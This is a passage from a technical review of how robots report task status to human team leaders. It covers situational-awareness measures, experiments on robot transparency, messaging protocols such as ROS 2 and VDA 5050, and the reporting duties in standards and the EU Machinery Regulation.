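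SAGAT tests what people actually know, but *A Framework for Dynamic Situational Awareness in Human Robot Teams* (Senaratne, Tian and colleagues, 2025) points out two drawbacks. The test requires freezing the task at random, which nobody can do in a real rescue, and its questions may change what people pay attention to. For example, if the researcher has asked twice which robots are idle, the Lieutenant will probably start keeping track of idle robots.

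The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) avoids interruptions by having people rate themselves afterwards. They rate the demands of the situation (D), the attention they could supply (S) and their understanding (U). The usual overall score is:

```
SA = U − (D − S)
```

With this formula, someone can score higher because the task felt less demanding, without knowing anything more. People also can't account for what they never found out when they rate themselves, so the Lieutenant might rate his understanding highly if he never learned that the robot was stuck. *Human Situational Awareness and Workload during Heterogeneous Autonomous Vehicle Hazard Monitoring* (Wang, Xing and colleagues, 2026) cites a direct comparison in which SAGAT captured the accuracy of people's knowledge, while SART was more closely related to their confidence.

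Researchers can also infer awareness from behaviour. Senaratne and colleagues define latency as the delay between a robot needing help and its operator realising this. An observer beside the robot can note when it needs help, and the operator's comments or eye movements help to identify when the operator realises. This works in the field, but actions alone are an imperfect guide, because an operator may notice a problem at once and decide to deal with another robot first. Researchers can instead stage events for people to notice. In *Better Situational Awareness in AR-HRC*, Qu, Fronk and colleagues (2026) used a remote-controlled car as a moving hazard and had a person walk past during a search task.

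Task results, such as the number of victims found, are a less direct measure of the leader's awareness because they also depend on luck and on whether robots break down.

In a team, it also matters who has the information. The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) defines team situation awareness as the degree to which every member has the awareness that their own responsibilities require. If a commander has borrowed a robot that the lieutenant still plans to use, the commander's knowledge of where it is doesn't help the lieutenant.

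### Live updates from a robot in another room

The experiment closest to the locked garage door is in *Bridging the Awareness Gap* (Zhao, Duggi and Yuan, 2026). Thirty adults each asked for an item, such as water or a snack, and a mobile robot went to fetch it from a separate area while Pepper, a humanoid robot, stayed with the person. Each participant experienced two conditions. In one, Pepper announced each stage of the job, such as searching or grasping, and showed progress on a tablet. If the mobile robot failed, Pepper told the person and asked whether to try again. In the other condition, the mobile robot dealt with failures by itself, and the person heard about trouble only if the whole task failed.

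| Average | Hidden execution | Live updates |
|---|---|---|
| Share of the time that people attended to the task | 15.8% | 84.6% |
| Self-rated understanding (1–5) | 3.12 | 4.31 |
| Self-rated dependability and control (1–5) | 3.36 | 4.18 |
| Total time (seconds) | 196 | 187 |
| Tasks that succeeded | 86.7% | 90.0% |

The differences in attention and both ratings were statistically significant, but those in total time and success were not. Most participants (83%) preferred the live updates.

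Zhao and colleagues treat the rise in attention as a benefit because people stayed engaged with the task. The extra attention may be harmless when someone is waiting for a snack, but reports are supposed to let a leader stop watching the robot. A lieutenant who spent 85% of his time following one robot would have little left for the other four. The experiment didn't measure workload or test what people knew, and relied instead on their ratings of their own understanding.

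Even in the hidden condition, people learned the outcome, because they heard about a final failure and saw the robot come back with the item when it succeeded. That is roughly what a requestor gets under the 2008 progress rules, so the experiment mostly measured what updates during the task add to a report at the end. Zhao and colleagues did not test notices of failure alone, which they think might bring similar benefits with less interaction. The results also cannot separate the effect of the spoken updates from that of the tablet or of being asked before a retry.

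The extra conversation delayed the robot's start, which took about 50 seconds with live updates and 33 without them. With live updates, the robot then happened to finish its part 25 seconds faster, possibly because it had less trouble grasping the items, so the total times were about the same. If it had grasped equally well in both conditions, the live updates might have made the whole job slower.

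### Saying what the robot is doing, and why

In *The influence of interdependence and a transparent or explainable communication style* (Verhagen, Neerincx and Tielman, 2022), 72 people worked online with a virtual robot in a simulated search and rescue task. The robot was silent with one group. With the others, it said what it was doing, said what it was doing and why, or adapted its messages to their relevance and the time pressure. Each person did the task twice, once with the work divided up and once with the two partners depending heavily on each other, partly because the robot could not carry critically injured adults. The researchers measured awareness with SAGAT-style questions about the robot.

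People generally trusted and understood the robot more when it communicated, and there was no evidence that this increased their workload. Compared with silence, awareness was higher only when the robot explained itself and the partners depended heavily on each other. The robot that just said what it was doing, the nearest equivalent to the 2008 reports, brought no reliable gain in awareness. With only about 18 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a modest gain.

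When the partners depended more on each other, people knew more about the robot but the team did worse, presumably because the work was harder to coordinate. Workload also rose and trust fell. But the link between awareness and performance was stronger in that version, so knowing what the robot was doing seems to have mattered more when people's own work depended on it. This supports sending reports to a lieutenant whose plan relies on a robot, and gives less reason to send them to someone who is merely on the same team.

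Adding a reason to a notification can make it more useful. *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness* (2018) reviews experiments with RoboLeader, a software assistant that recommended route changes for a convoy of robotic vehicles. One version only notified the person of the recommendation. Another added a reason, such as "Dense Fog ahead", and a third also gave the age of the information. In the first experiment, where people knew little about the alternative route, adding the reason helped them choose better routes and made them less likely to accept recommendations uncritically, without increasing their workload. Adding the age of the information removed the benefit, perhaps because people found it hard to interpret.

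People reported more trust in the two versions with which they performed worse, so a researcher who measured only trust would have recommended the wrong design. In a second experiment, where participants could see information about both routes, the reasons seemed to harm people prone to complacency more than they helped anyone else.

These were recommendations that people had to accept or reject, unlike a report that a robot has failed. The results still give some experimental support for including the reason in a failure report, at least when the recipient has no other way to see it. If a camera already shows the locked garage door, stating the reason may add little.

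### The Autonomous Squad Member

Other experiments used the Autonomous Squad Member, a simulated robot that carries supplies for an infantry squad. In *Using Agent Transparency To Support Situation Awareness Of The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and Chen, 2017), 60 people watched for threats in a virtual environment while tracking the robot on a display. The display had four versions. The simplest showed the robot's current state, including its location, goal and resources. The second added the main reason for its actions. The third also showed predictions, such as when it would arrive, and the fourth added how uncertain the information was.

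The researchers again used SAGAT-style questions. When the display included predictions, people understood the robot's reasoning better and predicted more accurately what would happen to it. The differences were modest. In *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, the choice of display accounted for roughly 6% of the variation in awareness scores (η² of about 0.06) and 10% of that in trust (η² of about 0.10). Information about uncertainty brought no further gain.

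People's knowledge of the robot's current state did not differ between the four displays, presumably because all of them showed it. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about the value of basic status information. People also had to consult a screen for the information, and the robot did not send a message when something changed.

The gain in awareness did not appear in a later experiment with the same robot. Wright, Chen and Lakhmani (2020), in *Agent Transparency and Reliability in Human-Robot Interaction*, varied how much the robot revealed and how reliable it was. Neither made a difference to awareness, workload or target detection. Reliability did affect trust, and people remained doubtful about the robot long after it had made errors. Reports should therefore not be expected to make people trust an unreliable robot. If a robot often fails and accurately reports its failures,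 the Lieutenant ought to trust it less, so a fall in his trust would be a sign that the reports were working.

Workload did not differ between displays in the 2017 experiment or in an earlier one reported in *Agent Transparency And The Autonomous Squad Member* (Selkowitz, Lakhmani and colleagues, 2016). But extra information can slow people down even if they don't feel busier. In two experiments with software that recommended plans for unmanned vehicles, people made the best decisions when the software showed the most information. In the second experiment, they also took longer to respond.

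How busy people are may affect their performance more than how a robot talks to them. In a study of 32 people by Wright, Lakhmani and Chen, task load influenced performance more than whether the robot communicated in a directive style, although the style had some effect on workload and response time. In all of these experiments, people dealt with a single robot or assistant, so the workload results may not hold for a lieutenant receiving reports from five robots.

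### Giving information before anyone asks

Researchers who study teamwork distinguish between pushing information (sending it unasked) and pulling it (requesting it). *Synthetic Teammates as Team Players* (Cooke, Demir and McNeese, 2016) describes a series of experiments in which pushing matters a great deal. A team of three flies a simulated drone on 40-minute missions to photograph targets. The navigator tells the pilot about the next target, the pilot and photographer agree on a height and speed, and the photographer tells the others whether the picture is good. That last message closely resembles a 2008 completion report. Until it arrives, the pilot doesn't know whether to fly on or go round again.

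The researchers replaced the human pilot with a program that was built on a model of human cognition and communicated by text chat. In 120 test runs with simple software partners, it scored 889 overall, compared with an average of 767 for human pilots in a later experiment. Cooke and colleagues nevertheless expected it to do less well in a team than on its own, particularly because it would send and request information at the wrong times.

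In these studies, teams with an artificial member have both volunteered ("pushed") and requested ("pulled") less information than all-human teams, which has contributed to weaker coordination and poorer performance. The researchers measured team awareness by introducing unexpected obstacles and checking whether the members who were needed, and only those, noticed and dealt with them. *Team Coordination of Team Situation Awareness in Human-Autonomy Teaming* (2019) describes effective communication in such a task as anticipating what teammates will need and pushing it before they have to pull it.

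This is probably the best experimental support for unprompted reports in general, but it doesn't show that a reporting rule would help. The artificial pilot differed from a human one in many ways besides how much information it volunteered, including how well it understood chat messages. Anticipating what a teammate needs is also more demanding than following a rule. The 2008 rules would make the photographer report each finished picture, but they would not prompt the navigator to describe the next target early enough for the pilot to prepare.

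### How much operators need to know

Senaratne and colleagues dispute the assumption, made in most experiments, that more awareness is better. They interviewed 16 people who had repeatedly worked with robots, in jobs ranging from tunnel searches and apple harvesting to surgical practice. All 16 said the amount they needed to know changed during a mission. They needed to know more when a robot entered difficult terrain, when it might hurt somebody, or when they had several robots to supervise, and less once a robot was doing routine work in a familiar place. Knowing more than necessary can tire people and leave them less able to do anything else.

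Eleven of the interviewees described acting late, mainly because they had been slow to realise that a robot needed them. One was slow to notice a low-battery warning while looking elsewhere on the screen. Another missed a pop-up message during a different task and kept a robot waiting for new sandpaper. In both cases the system had already presented the information, so requiring the robot to send it would have changed nothing. A third person saw that a robot wasn't moving, thought it had broken down, and disrupted its work. The robot was planning, and a message that it had started to plan might have prevented the disruption.

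Fourteen of the 16 interviewees worked in robotics research or engineering, and people with less technical knowledge may have different problems. The interviews also can't show how often these problems happen or how much a report would reduce them.

In *Influence of Operator Expertise on Robot Supervision and Intervention*, Jiang, Sikka and colleagues (2026) examined what people do when a robot gives no notice of trouble. Eleven novices, eleven people with some experience and five experienced operators watched a simulated robot explore four tunnels. They could help it once in each tunnel by placing a waypoint on the map. The researchers then ran the simulation forward to see how much ground the robot would have covered as a result.

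Novices stepped in significantly earlier than the other two groups, who gave the robot more time to free itself. The robot did not cover significantly more ground after a novice's help than when left alone, whereas help from the other groups improved its coverage. A quick response therefore doesn't always indicate good awareness. Novices were about as confident as the experienced operators, averaging 7.0 and 6.8 out of 10, while the middle group averaged 4.2. Eight of the 27 participants gave no complete ratings. The analysis treats the 108 interventions as independent, although each person contributed four, so it probably overstates the certainty of the differences between groups.

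Most participants said they would prefer the robot to ask for help. The robot never did so in the experiment, so this result doesn't show whether asking would improve their decisions. In one tunnel, the robot went back along a long passage it had already explored and ignored a shorter unexplored one, and only a few participants noticed. The 2008 rules would not have helped, because the robot was still carrying out its task and had not finished any action.

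### Does a good display make messages unnecessary?

A designer might argue that leaders don't need messages if they have a good shared display. Suppose a screen shows each robot's position, current task and status. When the commander borrows a robot, its symbol changes colour, and the lieutenant can see this when he next plans a move. The display doesn't interrupt him, and it lets him spot things that no rule covers, such as two robots heading for the same gap. It also keeps information available, whereas a spoken message is lost if he misses it. The 2017 squad robot experiment gives this view some support, since a fuller display improved awareness without adding to workload.

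But somebody has to watch the display. According to *Attune* (2026), people who supervise robots remotely in mature deployments either monitor camera feeds continuously or respond to alerts. Ten of the people Senaratne and colleagues interviewed relied on regular visual scans. Some kept mental track of how long ago they had last looked at each robot, which was an extra task. Eleven used systems with audio alerts for events such as a failed task, an idle robot or a robot coming back into radio contact. They found these helpful when they were looking elsewhere, but warned that people start to ignore alerts if there are too many. Some wanted short spoken messages instead of beeps, and one suggested no alert for something the operator had already seen.

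Wang and colleagues directly compared a display with cues that people don't need to watch. Eighteen postgraduates and research staff monitored a simulated self-driving car and a drone while other vehicles converged on them. They used camera views on three large screens, a vest that vibrated to show where a hazard was, or both. They rated their awareness higher with the vest than with the screens alone, and their workload no higher, whether or not the screens were also on.

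That result is weaker evidence against displays than it seems, because people rated their own awareness using SART. Someone wearing the vest with the screens off might feel well informed because the signal is simple and clear, while knowing nothing about the rest of the scene. The task also suited the vest, since people had to report where the hazards were. The Lieutenant could learn from a vibration that something had happened to the robot on his left, but not that it had abandoned a search because of a locked door.

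Better evidence that messages help people who already have a display comes from the experiment with the four-legged robot Spot. People had a map in every session, but the robot explored more ground when it also sent well-chosen alerts. With a message, the leader knows when to look at the display, which can show far more detail than the message. But even a shared display doesn't show who has looked at it, so the brigade commander in Klein and colleagues' example still called his staff on the radio.

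### What a test of the 2008 rules would need

The table separates the outcomes that improved from those that showed no clear difference.

| Experiment | What people received | Improved | No clear difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Running updates, a progress display and requests for confirmation | Self-rated understanding and dependability | Total time, success rate |
| Verhagen and colleagues | Statements of what the robot was doing | Trust, understanding of the robot | Awareness, workload |
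| Verhagen and colleagues | The same, with explanations | Trust, and awareness when interdependence was high | Workload |
| RoboLeader, first experiment | A notice with a reason, compared with a bare notice | Route choices | Workload |
| Selkowitz and colleagues (2017) | A display with reasons and predictions | Awareness, trust | Workload |
| Wright and colleagues (2020) | A display that revealed more | – | Awareness, workload, target detection |
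| Wang and colleagues | Vibrations that indicated hazards | Self-rated awareness | Workload |

None of these experiments isolates the effect of the 2008 rules. The studies by Zhao et al. and Verhagen et al. come closest to testing reports of starts and outcomes, but both used a continuing commentary on the robot's activity. The RoboLeader experiment tested explanations, and the squad robot experiments tested displays. None of the experiments had a higher authority borrow a robot without telling its leader, which is the situation the first notification rule was written for.

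To test the notification rules directly, researchers could give two sets of leaders the same robots, display and events, and apply the rules for only one set. The events would have to include a commander borrowing a robot, a robot leaving its search to investigate a noise, and a robot getting stuck during such a detour. Researchers could then pause the exercise to ask the leaders which robots were free, and measure how long they kept relying on a robot that was unavailable. The leaders would need other work to do at the same time, because otherwise they could watch the display and the reports would appear useless.

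Testing each rule separately would also be useful. If an experiment tested all three together, frequent notices about actions the robots started on their own might distract the leaders enough to hide the benefit of being told that the commander has taken a robot.

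## Reporting requirements in current robot software, standards and law

Ordinary robot software now does much of what the 2008 rules required a robot to do for a requestor. The protocols that carry tasks between programs already include messages for acknowledging a task and reporting its result, so developers don't need KAoS for these. It is harder to find a requirement that a robot tell a team leader about work that somebody else requested or that the robot started by itself.

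### Tasks in ROS 2

ROS 2, a widely used open-source framework for robot software, has a type of exchange called an action for tasks that take some time. A client requests the task and a server carries it out (Biggs, Perron and Loretz, 2019). At the sink, the client might be a program on the person's phone, and the server a program on the robot that fetches things.

The client sends a goal, such as bringing the wrench, and the server accepts or rejects it. This reply must reach the client, because otherwise the robot might carry out an action without the client knowing. According to ZettaScale Labs' documentation, an accepted goal moves to "executing" and ends as succeeded, aborted or canceled. The server can also send feedback along the way, such as a percentage, but the server's developer decides how often.

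The server sends the final report only if the client requests it. The client is supposed to request the result as soon as the server accepts the goal, and the server replies when the action ends. If the client makes this request, the effect is the same as that of a 2008 completion report. The server should also keep the result for a while so that other programs can request it, although a developer can set this period to zero.

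A goal is canceled if the client stops it and aborted if the server does. In the ROS 2 tutorial *Understanding ROS2 Actions*, a simulated turtle aborts one rotation because a request for another has arrived. A robot that found the garage door locked would normally abort its goal too, so the same status covers both interruption and failure, which the 2008 rules treat as different outcomes. The developer can add a field for the reason, but ROS 2 also allows a result that contains only the status.

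### Orders and states in VDA 5050

Many of the mobile robots in factories and warehouses take orders from a central program called fleet control. VDA 5050, a voluntary German standard, defines the messages between the robots and fleet control so that one program can run robots from several manufacturers. The current version is VDA's *Interface for the Communication between Mobile Robots and a Fleet Control* (2026).

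Each robot sends fleet control a state message at least every 30 seconds and whenever one of many listed events occurs. These include receiving an order, starting or stopping driving, a change in the load, a new error and a change in the status of any action. The robots don't check that the messages arrive, but each message describes the robot's whole state, so the next one usually makes up for a lost one.

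In VDA 5050, an action can be waiting, initializing, running, paused, retriable, finished or failed. "Finished" means only that the action succeeded, whereas in KAoS it also covers aborted and failed actions. A developer who copied the 2008 rule about finished actions into a VDA 5050 system without translating the term would get no reports of failure.

Two of the other states cover cases that the 2008 rules handle badly. A robot that suspends a task reports the action as "paused", so nobody has to infer this from another notice. "Retriable" describes an action that has failed but could succeed on another attempt, which fits the locked garage door well. The robot then waits for an instruction to try again or give up.

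Actions have no separate "cancelled" state, so when fleet control cancels an order, the robot reports its waiting actions as failed, along with any running ones that it can interrupt. It completes any action that it can't interrupt and reports the real outcome. Fleet control can match the failures to its own cancellation, but a person who later looks only at the list of actions can't tell a cancelled action from a breakdown.

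A robot must also report why it has rejected an order. For example, it sends `NO_ROUTE_TO_TARGET` if it can't reach a place in the order. If it is already working on a different order, it continues that one and sends `OTHER_ORDER_ACTIVE`. The 2008 rules require neither message.

VDA 5050 handles lost connections with a feature of its messaging system called a last will. When a robot connects to the broker, the server that passes messages on, it leaves a message for the broker to publish if the connection breaks unexpectedly. Fleet control then learns of the break even though the robot can no longer send anything. The robot continues to the last point on its route that fleet control has released, so its behaviour is fairly predictable. VDA warns against using this signal to check a robot's health, since a robot can be in trouble while its connection still works.

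### Drones and software agents

MAVLink is a message protocol for drones. According to MAVLink's *Command Protocol*, a ground station that gets no acknowledgement resends its command, and gives up after a certain number of attempts. During a long command, the drone reports that the work is in progress, with the percentage completed if it has one. It must then send a final message reporting the command as accepted, failed or cancelled.

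The documentation for PX4, an open-source autopilot that uses the same codes, explains "accepted" as "Command ACCEPTED and EXECUTED". For a short command, one message is both the acknowledgement and the completion report. That saves a message, but a reader who takes "accepted" literally may think that the drone hasn't carried out the command yet. PX4 also lists separate codes for a command that the drone rejects temporarily, denies permanently or doesn't support.

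In 2002 the Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) standardised a protocol for requests to software agents. An agent either refuses a request or agrees to it and later reports that the action is done or has failed. It can skip the agreement if the job is quick. The 2008 acknowledgement and progress rules cover nearly the same events, but not refusal.

Agent2Agent, which Google released in 2025, lets AI agents from different companies give each other tasks. In its 2025 versions, a task's status can be submitted, working, completed, failed, canceled, rejected, or waiting for input or authorisation.

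| Protocol | Acceptance | Start | Completion | Cancellation | Failure | Who receives the message |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROS 2 actions | Accepted or rejected | Executing | Succeeded | Canceling, then canceled | Aborted | The client; any program can also follow status changes |
| VDA 5050 | State message showing the order, or an error | Initializing or running | Finished | Reported as failed | Failed or retriable | Fleet control |
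| MAVLink commands | Same code as completion | In progress, for long commands | Accepted | Cancelled | Failed | The sender of the command |
| FIPA request (2002) | Agree or refuse | No message | Inform | Separate exchange | Failure | The agent that made the request |
| Agent2Agent (2025) | Submitted or rejected | Working | Completed | Canceled | Failed | The agent that made the request |

All of these except FIPA's protocol can show that a requested task has started, although the 2008 rules don't require robots to report this. The status can still be wrong if the robot misjudges its own work.

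### When the leader is not the requestor

These protocols don't replace the notification rules, as the last column of the table shows. Suppose the robots on the pier ran on ROS 2 and the Commander's software sent one of them to look behind the shed. His software would be the client, so the acceptance, feedback and result would all go to him. Nothing would go to the Lieutenant, whose plan also depends on that robot.

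The Lieutenant's laptop could still receive this information, because a ROS 2 server broadcasts each change in a goal's status to any program that subscribes. Biggs and colleagues intended these broadcasts for inspecting a running system, and the client itself doesn't use them. The broadcasts would show when the robot accepted a goal and when the goal succeeded or was aborted. This improves in one respect on the 2008 rules, under which the Lieutenant is never notified that a borrowed robot has finished. But the message that identifies a goal contains only an ID and a time, according to ROS Index's *action_msgs*, so he would have to find out some other way who had sent the robot and where.

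A self-initiated action is even easier to miss. If the robot decides to investigate a noise, the program that makes this decision can be the client and the robot's navigation program can be the server. The two programs can then exchange every message the protocol requires without any message leaving the robot.

To add the missing notices, a developer could put another program in front of the server, much like a KAoS guard. It would look up the current leader and send a notice whenever a goal came from anyone else, including the robot itself. The developer would have to add the sender's identity to the goal description, whose contents ROS 2 lets developers define, so that the program could check who had sent each goal.

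VDA 5050 mostly avoids the problem by letting only fleet control give orders. The requestor and the leader are then the same program, and a manager who wants to borrow a robot has to go through it. The main exception is a person who takes over a robot at its control panel. The robot then reports that its operating mode has changed to "intervened", in which case it keeps its current order for later, or to "manual", in which case it drops the order.

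This comes close to the 2008 rule about requests from a higher authority. It works better in one way, because the robot sends a single message for the whole takeover instead of a notice for every command. However, the mode doesn't show who took over the robot or why.

VDA 5050 covers actions that a robot starts by itself less fully. Fleet control can require the robot to ask permission before it leaves its planned path to get round an obstacle, which is stricter than a start notice. But a robot reports only actions that belong to an order, an immediate command or a zone on its map, so going to investigate a noise would not appear among its reported actions. The robot could mention the detour in a field for additional information, but fleet control may use that field only for display and debugging.

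Fleet control is software, so a report can reach it without reaching a person. The fleet control software and the way the site has set it up determine whether a warehouse shift leader hears that a robot has failed, and VDA 5050 covers neither.

### What technical standards ask for

Standards for human-robot systems tend to start with what a person needs to know and leave the choice of messages to the designer. *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements* (Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues, 2026) collects 361 requirements from 14 sources, including standards from NASA, the US Federal Aviation Administration and the International Organization for Standardization, and sorts them into 21 categories. Two categories, "system status visibility" (35 requirements) and "robot mode change notification" (10), are close to the subject of the 2008 rules and together contain about an eighth of the total.

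A designer can often satisfy a visibility requirement with a display. A notification requirement is closer to the 2008 rules because the system has to alert the person when something changes. NASA's human-system standard, as quoted by Mavridou and colleagues, contains both kinds. A robotic system must provide its operator with "system state and projection of future state, including failure or decrements in performance". It also "shall notify the human operator of mode changes of any safety-critical operations".

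The status requirement goes further than the 2008 rules, which don't require a robot to predict anything. One of NASA's examples compares a robot's remaining battery power with the distance it has to travel, and includes the uncertainty of the estimate. A robot that met this requirement would show that it might not get back from the far end of the pier before its battery ran out. Under the 2008 rules, the Lieutenant would hear about the problem only when the trip failed.

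The requirement about modes is narrower. If a robot leaves a search that isn't safety-critical to investigate a noise, and stays in the same autonomous mode, NASA's rule would not require a notice, although leaving could disrupt the leader's plan just as much.

Mavridou and colleagues also argue that a robot should report the type and severity of an error, because a person can't choose a suitable response to a generic failure report. The 2008 rules don't require this. An FAA requirement in the collection recommends warning the user of a failure early enough for them to adjust to the change in workload.

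As a check, the researchers classified another 448 requirements from 19 other sources. Of these, 40 concerned status visibility and six concerned mode changes. Only one concerned recovery from failure, compared with 11 in the original collection. The researchers consider this a real gap in how people specify such systems. Of the 61 requirements from emergency response, seven concerned status and none concerned mode changes or recovery from failure, even though rescue robots often work where nobody can see them.

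Requirements about coordination between several people or robots were also rare, with five in the original collection and eight in the second. A rule about borrowed robots would probably belong there. Some of this scarcity may come from the choice of sources, because the researchers left out work that dealt only with shared goals or joint intentions in older research on software agents. The 2008 rules grew out of that tradition. The counts also measure only how often documents mention a subject, not how many robots meet the requirements or which requirements matter most.

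### The EU Machinery Regulation

VDA 5050 is optional, and a technical standard usually binds a designer only if a contract or law refers to it. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), usually called the Machinery Regulation, is binding and requires certain machines to inform a person. It applies from 20 January 2027, when it replaces a 2006 directive. The EU amended it in July 2026, but a Northern Ireland Assembly note on the amendment gives the same starting date. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* reports that the European Commission must add requirements from the EU's AI Act to the regulation, and that these requirements will apply from August 2028.

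The relevant duty covers autonomous mobile machinery, such as an autonomous forklift. These are mobile machines with a mode in which they carry out all their essential safety functions without an operator's constant involvement. Where relevant, such a machine must have a supervisory function, through which the person responsible for supervising it (the supervisor) receives information from a distance and can give a few orders.

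The information must give the supervisor "a complete and accurate view of the operation, movement and safe positioning" of the machine. It must also alert the supervisor to unforeseen or dangerous situations, present or imminent, that require intervention. The 2008 rules do not mention imminent situations or require reports to be accurate. Where current technology cannot fully meet the regulation's requirements, the manufacturer must come as close as possible.

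The regulation is meant to protect health and safety, so it is less helpful to someone who only wants to know how the work is going. If a pallet has slipped partly off an autonomous forklift's forks and might fall on somebody, the forklift must alert its supervisor. The regulation probably doesn't require an alert if the pallet the forklift came to collect is missing, because its requirements apply only where the corresponding hazard exists, and here nobody is in danger. VDA 5050, by contrast, gives an attempt to pick up a missing object as an example of a critical error, which a robot must report.

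A supervisor also has much less authority than a team leader. The supervisory function is only allowed to let the supervisor stop the machine, start it or move it to a safe position, and only while the supervisor can see its movement and working area, directly or on a screen. Telling the forklift to fetch a different pallet would require some other system. The information can therefore be enough for a supervisor to prevent an accident but not enough for anyone to revise a plan.

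The regulation treats loss of contact more strictly than the 2008 rules do. The machine must not be able to operate if the supervisory function is not active, so a forklift can't keep working unnoticed after its supervisory system shuts down. The relevant section doesn't specify how long a connection may drop before the function counts as inactive, so manufacturers will presumably have to decide this in their risk assessments. Under a strict reading, underground search teams could no longer let robots leave radio range for ten minutes at a time, but a warehouse with good wireless coverage would be less affected.

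Even if the function is active, the supervisor may be doing something else when an alert arrives, because the regulation describes the surveillance as "non permanent".

Under the regulation, a machine that a person drives by remote control must stop automatically if it doesn't detect a validation signal from the controls within a specified time. The signal works like a heartbeat, and stopping when it is lost protects people nearby even if nobody notices that the connection has failed.

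The regulation excludes machinery specially designed for military or police purposes, so it would not cover some of the robots discussed so far, such as one built to catch intruders on a naval pier.

### How these duties compare with the 2008 rules

| | 2008 rules | VDA 5050 | NASA requirements quoted above | EU Machinery Regulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be told | The requestor, and in some cases the team leader | Fleet control | The human operator | The supervisor |
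| Which events | Acceptance and end of requested actions; requests from above; start and end of self-initiated actions | Changes in orders, actions, errors, load or operating mode, plus an update at least every 30 seconds | Present and predicted state, including failures; mode changes in safety-critical operations | Operation, movement and position; unforeseen or dangerous situations that need intervention |
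| Is routine completion covered? | Yes | Yes | Not specifically | Not specifically |
| Who is answerable if no report comes? | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified | The manufacturer or seller, if the machine doesn't meet the requirements |

Safety rules may not require the reports a leader needs to assign work, such as notice that a routine task is finished. A forklift that has safely put down its last pallet poses no new danger, so a safety rule has little reason to make it report that it is done. The shift leader, however, may have another job waiting for it. A display that gives a complete view of the machine's operation might show that it is idle, but the shift leader would have to look at it.

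The bottom row matters most after something has gone wrong. The 2008 rules assign the duty to report to the robot, which can't be held accountable, and don't specify which person is responsible if it fails to report. KAoS could at least check for unfulfilled duties and alert the people in charge. VDA 5050 explicitly leaves open how operators, manufacturers and suppliers of fleet control share responsibility.

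The Machinery Regulation requires EU member states to set penalties for manufacturers, their representatives, importers and distributors who break its rules. These can include criminal penalties for serious infringements. A company that sells an autonomous forklift with no way of alerting its supervisor could face a penalty. If the forklift sends the alert but the supervisor is away from the screen, the regulation is less useful for deciding who is responsible, because it governs how companies design and build machines. Responsibility would then depend on other law, such as national rules on safety at work, and on what the employer had asked the supervisor to do.

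None of these texts except the 2008 rules deals directly with a robot that somebody higher up has borrowed. Suppose a site manager uses fleet control to send a forklift to another building while a shift leader is counting on it to load a lorry. The forklift reports every step to fleet control, as VDA 5050 requires, and its supervisor in a control room can see that it is moving safely. The shift leader may still find out only when the lorry is due to leave and half the pallets haven't been loaded. Fleet control has the information to notify the shift leader when the manager places the order, but the site would have to write a rule requiring it to do so.
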